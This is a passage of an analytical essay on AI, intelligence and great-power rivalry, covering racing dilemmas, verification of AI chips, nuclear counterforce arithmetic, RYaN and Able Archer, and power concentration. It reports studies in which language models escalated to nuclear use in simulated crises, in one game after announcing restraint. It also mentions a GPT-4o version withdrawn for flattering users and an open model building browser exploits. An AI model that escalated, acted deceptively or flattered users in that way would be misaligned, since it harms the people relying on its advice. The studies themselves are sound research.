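If this strategy is right, the third premise applies to spying rather than to AI itself. States would have to keep up with each other in spying, because any state that lost sight of its rivals' projects could no longer deter them.

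### A trap or a matter of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued a few months earlier, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that prospect would also give rivals good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Rivals who could spy on the project might instead steal enough to keep pace, so the United States would gain little by racing. Losing control of a superintelligence would also be catastrophic, and even a controlled one could give a few people overwhelming power at home.

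They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative numbers give each state these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring would be enough.

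The conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even if it trusts the other to hold back.

Ordinary intelligence gathering looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. A state still benefits from reading the messages of a government that has stopped spying, and that government may never find out. An agreement not to build superintelligence might therefore hold even if an agreement to stop spying would not. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a good argument against racing to build a single, extremely dangerous system, but it gives little reason to expect states to stop collecting information about each other.

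### Nobody can be sure of winning

Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, gives another reason to hold back: no state can justifiably be confident that it would win. Drexler lists ten uncertainties, including what the next AI systems will be able to do, what rivals have stolen, and whether governments can trust their own intelligence agencies. For example, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023, so American officials who thought those systems were secure had misjudged who was ahead.

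Drexler thinks this uncertainty could push states towards cooperation, and that removing it would be dangerous because a state certain it was losing might take desperate measures. Kreps, however, sees uncertainty as the main danger. Both can be right because they are describing different kinds of uncertainty. States have reason to be cautious when they don't know whether racing will benefit them, as in a race with low decisiveness, but they may imagine the worst when they don't know how far ahead a rival is, as American officials did in the late 1950s.

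### What verification would reveal

Rivals could reassure each other by letting outsiders inspect what they are doing. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame the difficulty of striking this balance for the scarcity of arms control agreements.

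The problem is smallest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the state doesn't use it throughout its economy. AI in general fails both conditions. A language model that summarises newspapers for a bank can also summarise intercepted messages for a spy agency, so limits on AI decision support would be extremely hard to check. The very large data centres needed for the most advanced training are easier to spot. Each method of checking exposes something different:

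| Method | What a rival would learn | What else it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Watching construction and electricity use from outside (Katzke and Futerman) | Where the largest data centres are | Little that satellites don't already show |
| Registering factories, chips and data centres | How much computing power each country has | Which sites to attack first |
| AI inspectors on site (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Whether a site is building a forbidden system | In principle nothing, if both sides trust the inspector |
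| Searching for undeclared systems | Whether a country is hiding a powerful AI | Secret military computing |

*Part III* of a series on hardware safeguards (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that would come with each AI chip and could confirm how the owner was using the chip, without the owner having to show inspectors everything. Rival countries could design the processor together, or each could supply one so that neither had to trust the other's. Inspectors from several countries would monitor production and take apart a sample of finished devices.

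If inspectors test one device in 1,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one when 1,000 devices have been tampered with, and a 95% chance when 3,000 have. This protects fairly well against a secret project large enough to train a leading model. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a finished model, and random sampling would almost never catch that. They expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for cheats, so even a successful agreement would leave a good deal of spying in place.

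### Promising not to use an advantage

A state could also keep its lead and try to convince others that it won't use that lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it got powerful AI first.

Promises alone are weak, because a state that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promises until it was strong enough to break them. Spending money to show goodwill has the same flaw. Putting valuable assets in escrow, which the state would lose if it broke its word, might work better, but only if the assets were worth more than the state expected to gain by breaking its promise. Leaders also change, so a rival that trusts today's government may not trust the next one.

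The most convincing measure would be to build AI systems that can't or won't help attack another country's sovereignty. Rivals would have to verify both that the known systems had this limit and that there were no secret systems. The first check could reveal how to build better AI, and the second could require tracking large amounts of computing nationwide. Developers also can't yet make a model reliably refuse certain requests.

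Patell and Guest reply that restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it in that case, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to crush the rival. The overall danger is 12.5%. If partial reassurance halves the last of the three probabilities, the danger falls to about 6%, which may be low enough to make a preventive war look riskier than waiting. The argument seems right but limited, because reassurance is weakest when a rival is sure that the United States is about to win, which is also when it is most needed.

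### Whether companies face the same pressure

AI companies feel pressure to keep up. According to Brundage, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But companies were still releasing products with problems they could have found. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

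Companies that only use AI to get information face less pressure to keep up than states do. They can buy nearly the same tools as their competitors, and a private forecasting system doesn't seem to keep its lead for long. A company that falls behind can also leave the market or sue a competitor that steals its secrets, whereas a state can't move away from its neighbours or rely on a court to protect it from them. The main exceptions are companies in markets like high-speed trading.

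Competition between companies can still draw governments in. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign government that thinks this way may respond to a new commercial model as it would to a new weapon, even if the company's government had nothing to do with the model.

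## Nuclear forces and crises

Instability, the first danger in the fifth premise, would matter most between nuclear powers. Spy satellites seem to have made serious disputes between states rarer, but nuclear deterrence depends on neither side being able to find all of the other's weapons at once.

Deterrence works through the threat of retaliation, so each side needs a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back. Some missiles sit in concrete silos, whose positions are known. Others travel on trucks or in submarines and survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Russia and China have missile trucks, the United States has none, and Britain relies entirely on submarines.

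### How many launchers an attack would miss

If an attacker finds and destroys each of a country's 100 launchers independently with probability *p*, then on average 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
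| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The difference between 99% and 99.9%, which nobody would notice in most intelligence work, separates an attack on nuclear forces that will probably fail from one that will probably succeed.

A first strike can tempt a frightened leader even if some enemy launchers would survive it. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers with one missile each, and a first strike would destroy a fraction *p* of them, leaving the rest to fire back. The leader thinks there is a probability *w* that the enemy is about to attack, and cares only about how many missiles will hit the leader's own country. The expected number is 100*w* if the leader waits and 100(1 − *p*) if the leader strikes first, so striking first looks better whenever *w* is above 1 − *p*. That threshold is 50% if the strike would destroy half the launchers, and 1% if it would destroy 99% of them.

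Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. In this example, better targeting steadily reduces it. The example exaggerates the danger because it treats ten missiles as only ten times as bad as one, when most leaders would find even one unbearable. But the enemy can do the same calculation, see that it may be about to lose its weapons, and decide to strike first.

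The table also assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely if the same software estimates every location. Suppose the attacker's system is 99.9% reliable against each launcher, but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, such as mistaking a new type of decoy for a launcher, that would let it destroy only half of the real ones. The chance that none survives falls only from 90% to 86%, but the average number of survivors rises from 0.1 to 2.6. If the flaw exists, the attacker faces about 50 missiles. Even if the software were perfect in every other way, the chance of complete success could not exceed 95%.

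Shared errors can also make an attack more tempting. If a system has an independent 1% chance of missing each of 100 launchers, an attack destroys them all 37% of the time. If the system instead finds every launcher in 99 attacks out of 100 and none in the other, the average number of survivors is still one, but the attacker has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of facing the whole arsenal.

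### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 paper by the political scientists Lieber and Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear weapons are losing their protection. It argued that advances in accuracy, sensing and computing were making it much easier to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could launch. States have protected these forces by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press think that technology has weakened the first two methods, while cuts to arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the third.

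Lieber and Press report in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their article, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If misses are independent, two of the 2017 warheads have a 99% chance and three have a 99.9% chance, which are the steps in the table above. Attackers used to be limited to about two missile warheads per silo because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed. Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit.

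Some weapons perform less well. Press estimates that two warheads from the land-based Minuteman III have about a 96% chance of destroying a silo, before counting improved fuzes. In an attack on 100 silos, an average of four missiles would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 2%.

AI adds little to the search for missile silos, which don't move, but it matters more for finding truck-mounted missiles and submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and AI can search their data for a moving launcher far faster than analysts can.

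Press describes how the United States hunted Soviet submarines during the Cold War. It learned their routes and habits in peacetime, placed sensors where they had to pass, and practised following them. At times it was trailing every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and Moscow often did not know how exposed its submarines were. The safest part of a country's arsenal can therefore become vulnerable without the country noticing, so claims that submarines are invulnerable deserve suspicion.

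In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that an attacker with missile defences could also accept a less than perfect strike. If the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each single-warhead launcher, defences that stop 80% of the warheads launched in response raise the chance that nothing gets through from 37% to 82%. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the odds of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

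### Decoys, distance and doubt

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the main replies in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They accept that AI will help an attacker find nuclear weapons, particularly those carried on trucks, but think the attacker would have to succeed at too many hard tasks at once. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and defences that stopped 80% of them would still let about 40 through.

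The side hiding its forces can often respond cheaply. It can hang netting over roads, play recordings of submarines underwater or drive its launchers faster. On open ground, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach before a missile arrives.

Decoys can be very effective, but only if the attacker's software can't recognise them. Suppose a country adds 900 decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker has 300 warheads that never miss. If the software can't tell the vehicles apart, the attack destroys about 30 launchers and leaves 70. If it recognises 90% of the decoys, only 190 possible targets remain, and the attacker can hit them all. But if it also mistakes 2% of the real launchers for decoys, two survive.

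Building more launchers also helps. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* projects that China will have added 350 silo launchers by the 2030s. It describes silos as a poor way to survive a first strike, but includes survival among China's aims. If an attacker can destroy each launcher with 99% probability, going from 100 launchers to 450 cuts the chance of destroying them all from 37% to about 1%. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads. That figure rose from the previous year's largely because the American military published its own estimate, which suggests how uncertain even a simple count can be.

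The strongest reply is that nobody can test a disarming strike. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, its owner would need about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. Tracking a few launchers in peacetime would not show how the system performs when all of them scatter and the enemy jams its sensors. Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the American military's methods for estimating the reliability of its nuclear strikes may give commanders false confidence even in their own weapons.

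Press thinks a country can still build a nuclear force that would survive an attack, as long as it mixes different kinds of weapons and doesn't take their safety for granted. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears. Large arsenals spread across silos, trucks and submarines look safe for now, while a small one that depends on a few trucks looks much less safe.

AI could still increase the danger without finding all of a country's weapons, because a government may act on the fear that AI will find them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect an arms race more than a collapse of deterrence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also doubt that advanced AI could disarm a major power, but they worry that threatened states would authorize more people to order a launch, or would build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Russia reportedly still has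 a partly automatic Soviet-era system, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

### RYaN, a computer model of the threat

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared this kind of surprise attack and built an information system to warn them of it. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers in May 1981 that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them to look for the preparations as part of a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

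Officers at Soviet embassies watched for signs such as lights burning late in ministries, blood drives and unusual travel by officials. A KGB catalogue from the mid-1980s listed 292 indicators. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later revealed that Moscow had told its London staff to monitor the price paid to blood donors, even though donors in Britain are not paid.

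A computer model in Moscow used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data to compare Soviet strength with American strength, which was set at 100. Soviet officials thought their country would be safe at 60 and in grave danger at 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, described the model in a secret 1990 report that the US government released in 2015.

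That score measured relative strength and couldn't show whether Washington meant to attack. The search for signs of an attack had a different fault. Gordievsky said that many officers abroad doubted an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence.

Even honest reporting would have regularly produced alarming signs. If each of the 292 indicators appeared in 5% of ordinary weeks, Moscow would have seen about 15 of them in an ordinary week. The programme could have corrected for this by recording how often each sign appeared in quiet times and by giving equal weight to signs that no attack was coming. A language model that searches millions of messages for signs of war would need the same correction even more urgently, because it would find many more such signs.

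### Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO headquarters in Western Europe practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert and armed some with nuclear bombs. An American air force general, Leonard Perroots, advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response.

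Experts still disagree about how close this came to war. An American intelligence estimate concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. He says that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that RYaN was still far from complete in 1983.

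The alert is well documented, but it may have been a precaution. Settling the matter would require records of what the top Soviet leaders believed that week, and most of those remain closed. RYaN is therefore weak evidence that a decision-support system nearly caused a nuclear war, but much better evidence that an expensive system built to test a government's fears can reinforce them.

### False alarms and over-reliance

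Six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when the alert came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, as Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. A satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, according to NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

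An alarm is more credible when an attack already seemed likely. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only 0.1%. In a crisis, when the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. By the earlier rule, a leader who believed that figure would want to strike first if the strike could destroy more than half of the enemy's launchers. A programme like RYaN makes false alarms more dangerous because it makes people more fearful before the alarm sounds.

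Better AI could reduce false alarms to, say, one day in 10,000, or about one every 27 years. An alarm during the crisis would then mean a 91% chance of attack. This is an improvement, but an officer could serve an entire career without seeing the system make a mistake. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that automation bias could lead people in a crisis to defer to such a system over their own judgement. They add that automated systems tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and the start of a nuclear war would be unfamiliar.

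Leaders can rely too heavily on AI even when a human decides whether to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute notes that it is often unclear whether these promises cover software that assesses warnings or recommends targets. A president with ten minutes to respond and a screen showing a 91% chance of attack would still make the final decision, but would base it largely on the software's assessment.

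A missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, so leaders have little time to respond to a warning. If AI cuts the time needed to assess the warning from ten minutes to two, the leader could gain eight minutes to think. But the military may instead use the time saved to be ready to fire sooner, and its rival may then feel it has to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times in this way and make failures harder to deal with. It recommends independent reviews and tests with real users before anyone connects AI to systems close to nuclear weapons.

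### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike RYaN's computer, language models can recommend what to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that tested five models in simulated crises. All five escalated early on, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) is the largest recent test. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

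The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of these answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The average rate for threats and use combined was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official could exploit this, even unintentionally, by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

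In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of them when there was one. In one game, it had shown restraint for most of 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional move on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large tactical nuclear attack, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had an excellent record of GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but only from turns when GPT-5.2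 still had time to wait.

Payne's 95% is higher than the figure of under 2% partly because it is a share of games, not of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 48% of games.

The rules probably explain much of the rest. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so restraint was usually a losing strategy. Some prompts also told the models that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. The result shows that the models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but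 it is poor evidence of how often they would recommend using them to a real government.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17% to 33% of the time. The models also chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, although they mostly justified their choices in the language of cooperation and stability.

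All these tests leave out a lot. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options exclude sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers let models reject the listed options in arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments to generate hypotheses, because language models are not state leaders, bureaucracies or publics. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

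### When both sides make the same mistake

If rivals rely on similar AI systems, one misleading event could fool them both. Suppose each system misreads one ambiguous incident in 100. Both would misread the same incident one time in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but one time in 100 if their errors were identical. After a shared misreading, each side may put its forces on alert and take the other's alert as proof that it was right.

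So far there is only weak evidence that language models share errors of judgement in crises. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Solopova and colleagues found agreement of 0.41 among the models and 0.39 when the students were included. Jensen and colleagues found clear differences on escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs of models. The models do not seem to share a single approach to crises, but they could still share narrower mistakes, such as treating the same forged report as genuine or failing to recognise the same decoy.

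### More warning and more time

AI could also make a crisis safer. In the example where one alarm meant a 50% chance of attack, suppose a second, equally good system uses a different kind of sensor and reports nothing. By the same arithmetic, the chance of attack falls to about 1%. AI could make such checks easier and faster by comparing satellite, radar and other data within seconds. But if both systems interpret their data with the same flawed model, the second check may be worthless.

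Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent some accidents and give leaders more time. This seems right for routine tasks with clear rules, such as passing on orders. It is less clear that automation would help judge an enemy's intentions, because there are very few real cases to learn from.

Most surveillance helps attackers as well as defenders, but launch detection mainly helps defenders. An infrared satellite that detects the flare of a missile launch warns its owner without revealing where the enemy hides its other missiles. A network that follows every missile truck also gives its owner a list of targets. Governments could therefore put AI into launch detection first and accept limits on tracking each other's trucks and submarines. Such limits would be hard to verify because the same satellites often do both launch detection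 and tracking.

A government that trusts its second-strike force can also wait before acting on a warning. Press recommends having several kinds of nuclear weapons partly for this reason, since a country that feels safe doesn't have to assume the worst about every ambiguous sign. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Britain can therefore wait out a doubtful alarm, as long as no enemy has found the submarine.

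## Who ends up with the information advantage

Concentrated power, the other danger in the fifth premise, could arise without a war. A government or company that got ahead in information might use its lead to get further ahead, until nobody else could catch up or even tell what it was doing. The likelihood of this depends mostly on how much an early lead helps its holder extend it and how quickly rivals can get the same tools.

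### The data loop

The data loop that the Belfer Center applied to countries could also concentrate power, if better predictions bring in enough new data each round. Suppose a forecasting company gets 10% more data. In many statistical problems, random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so the company's error falls by about 5%. If that improvement attracts 6% more users, who supply 6% more data, the next round adds 3.6% and the one after about 2%, and the company ends up with roughly 25% more data than it started with. But if a 5% improvement attracts 12% more users, each round adds more than the last, and the company keeps growing until it runs out of new customers.

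For intelligence services, the loop in which data improves predictions, predictions bring power, and power brings in more data probably fades out. Ten million more photographs of Soviet wheat fields would not have revealed the Soviet plan to buy grain in 1972. Better predictions bring power only if somebody acts on them, and the CIA and the BND did nothing to stop the abuses they knew about in Operation Condor. Power also brings in less data than one might expect, because foreign targets grow more careful. A government can get data more easily at home, where it can order companies to hand it over.

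The loop looks strongest for the companies that build AI models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that closed developers, who keep their models on their own servers, could dominate in at least one technical area, potentially by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, so they often don't see how people use it.

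AI could also remove a limit on how much a large organisation can know. Employees hide mistakes from their managers and compete with other departments, so the organisation makes poor use of what its members know. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of a single AI would have the same values and could get the truth from each other by asking. An organisation staffed by them could therefore grow much larger before its internal conflicts outweighed the benefits of size.

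Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reasonably objected that even perfectly loyal workers may struggle to understand a huge and complicated plan, though Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Shah also found the argument compelling only if developers can make an AI reliably pursue its overseers' aims.

### What a decisive advantage would take

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Knowing more than everyone else is far from enough to provide one. If Iceland had a perfect map of every Russian and American missile launcher, it could publish or sell the map but couldn't use it to disarm either country.

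Information would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it revealed nearly all of the rivals' second-strike weapons, or some other way to stop them from resisting. The owner would also need the means to act before the information went out of date, and would have to keep rivals from copying whatever produced the lead.

Information comes closest to being enough by itself in hacking, because much of the work of attacking a rival's software is finding an unknown flaw in it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that a country or company far ahead in hacking could disable or take over many military AI systems at once. It also describes two broader routes to dominance. One is an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which an actor has enough skilled AI labour to overpower a country or the whole world, for example through better strategy and persuasion. The other is "outgrowing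 the world", in which a country or company becomes much richer than everyone else combined.

A country that starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%, would still take about 25 years to reach 99%. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate, but tripling a quarter of world output would give the United States only half of the new total.

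Both routes become more plausible if there is an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one more quickly. 80,000 Hours considers the routes speculative even then. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which a commenter on Dai's post quotes, gives one reason the lead might last. A project staffed by AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe, so its secrets would leak more slowly.

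### Three possible worlds

The 2021 forum series on AI prediction ends with three scenarios for who might hold the best prediction services.

| Scenario | What would bring it about | What it would be like |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant government | Its leads in intelligence and technology reinforce each other | Mostly peaceful, but the public may have a very false picture of events |
| Regional blocs | A few governments have the best services and the most private data | Trust and shared data within each bloc, suspicion and secrecy between them |
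| Wide diffusion | Free services are almost as good as private ones, or people can share data securely | Citizens can predict how policies will affect them, and small states gain by being open |

In the second scenario, governments need citizens' data, so they compete for citizens and promote ideology partly to keep them loyal. Small states that break the rules risk losing access to a bloc's data. In the third scenario, citizens who could suddenly see which policies served their interests might abandon old parties and alliances, and the turmoil could give authoritarian states a temporary advantage.

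These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the series found no strong evidence that AI prediction would dramatically change how states treat each other. So far, the models are spreading much as in the third scenario, but the data and computing power behind them are spreading much less, which fits the second scenario better.

### How fast states can catch up

Open-weight models are the best evidence that knowledge will spread, because any government with enough computers can run one without permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

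The lag depends partly on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds about the same lag by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions are unpublished.

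| Test | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers train on questions similar to those in the public tests. A government that wants to analyse unfamiliar secret material should probably expect a lag closer to eight months than three.

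Even eight months is short compared with the time a country would need to outgrow the world. If the country in the earlier example had AI to itself for only three months, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 26%. To outgrow the world, it would have to keep its monopoly on AI for decades at that growth rate, or grow far faster.

Faster progress would also make the same lag matter more. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 21 times as long. Evidence of rapid catching-up in 2026 is therefore only moderately reassuring about a future intelligence explosion.

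An older model can still do a great deal of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they repaired. A spy agency with this model could attack a target that is slow to update its software, even without the best hacker in the world.

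Falling prices help latecomers too. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year. After two years, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year.

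If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, a monitoring programme that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year. This matters a lot to a small foreign ministry that couldn't afford the programme before. But a rich rival can keep spending $1 million and get 13 times as much analysis, so lower prices alone don't change the ratio between them. The rival's extra spending is useful only if there is more to find. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

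### The same model with less to read

Suppose five of the 10 million messages in a foreign government's network mention a planned attack. One intelligence service intercepts all 10 million and can afford to have a model read them. Another uses the same model but intercepts only a random tenth of the messages, so it has a 41% chance of collecting at least one of the five. If it can afford to read only a seventh of what it collects, its chance of finding one falls to 7%.

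Computing power is similarly unequal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Small countries can rent computers abroad, but someone else can shut off the service and may be able to see what they run.

Open models help most with material that everybody can get, such as foreign newspapers, trade statistics and court records, and do little to reveal a rival's secret plans. A ministry with thirty analysts that now follows perhaps five countries could use them to follow fifty reasonably well. For small states, this may be the biggest effect of AI on what they know.

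A free model also carries the same kind of supplier risk as Crypto AG's machines. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data details required by the standard definition of open-source AI, so users can't easily rule out a hidden flaw. Since the leading open model is Chinese, a country that wants independence from American companies may have to accept this risk from China.

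### Companies with stronger models than they release

The forum series left out a fourth possibility, in which only technology companies have the best prediction services, because the author found it hard to guess what they would want. The omission looks more serious now that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours points out. Raschka's lag is relative to the best public model, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer by an amount outsiders don't know.

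A government with a slightly older model can still be better informed than an AI company with a stronger one, because it can combine the model with its secret sources. Most AI companies have no spy satellites and can't legally tap a foreign ministry's phones. But the company has a clear advantage on questions about AI itself. Its staff may know months before any official that the next model can find software flaws much faster, and they can decide when to disclose it.

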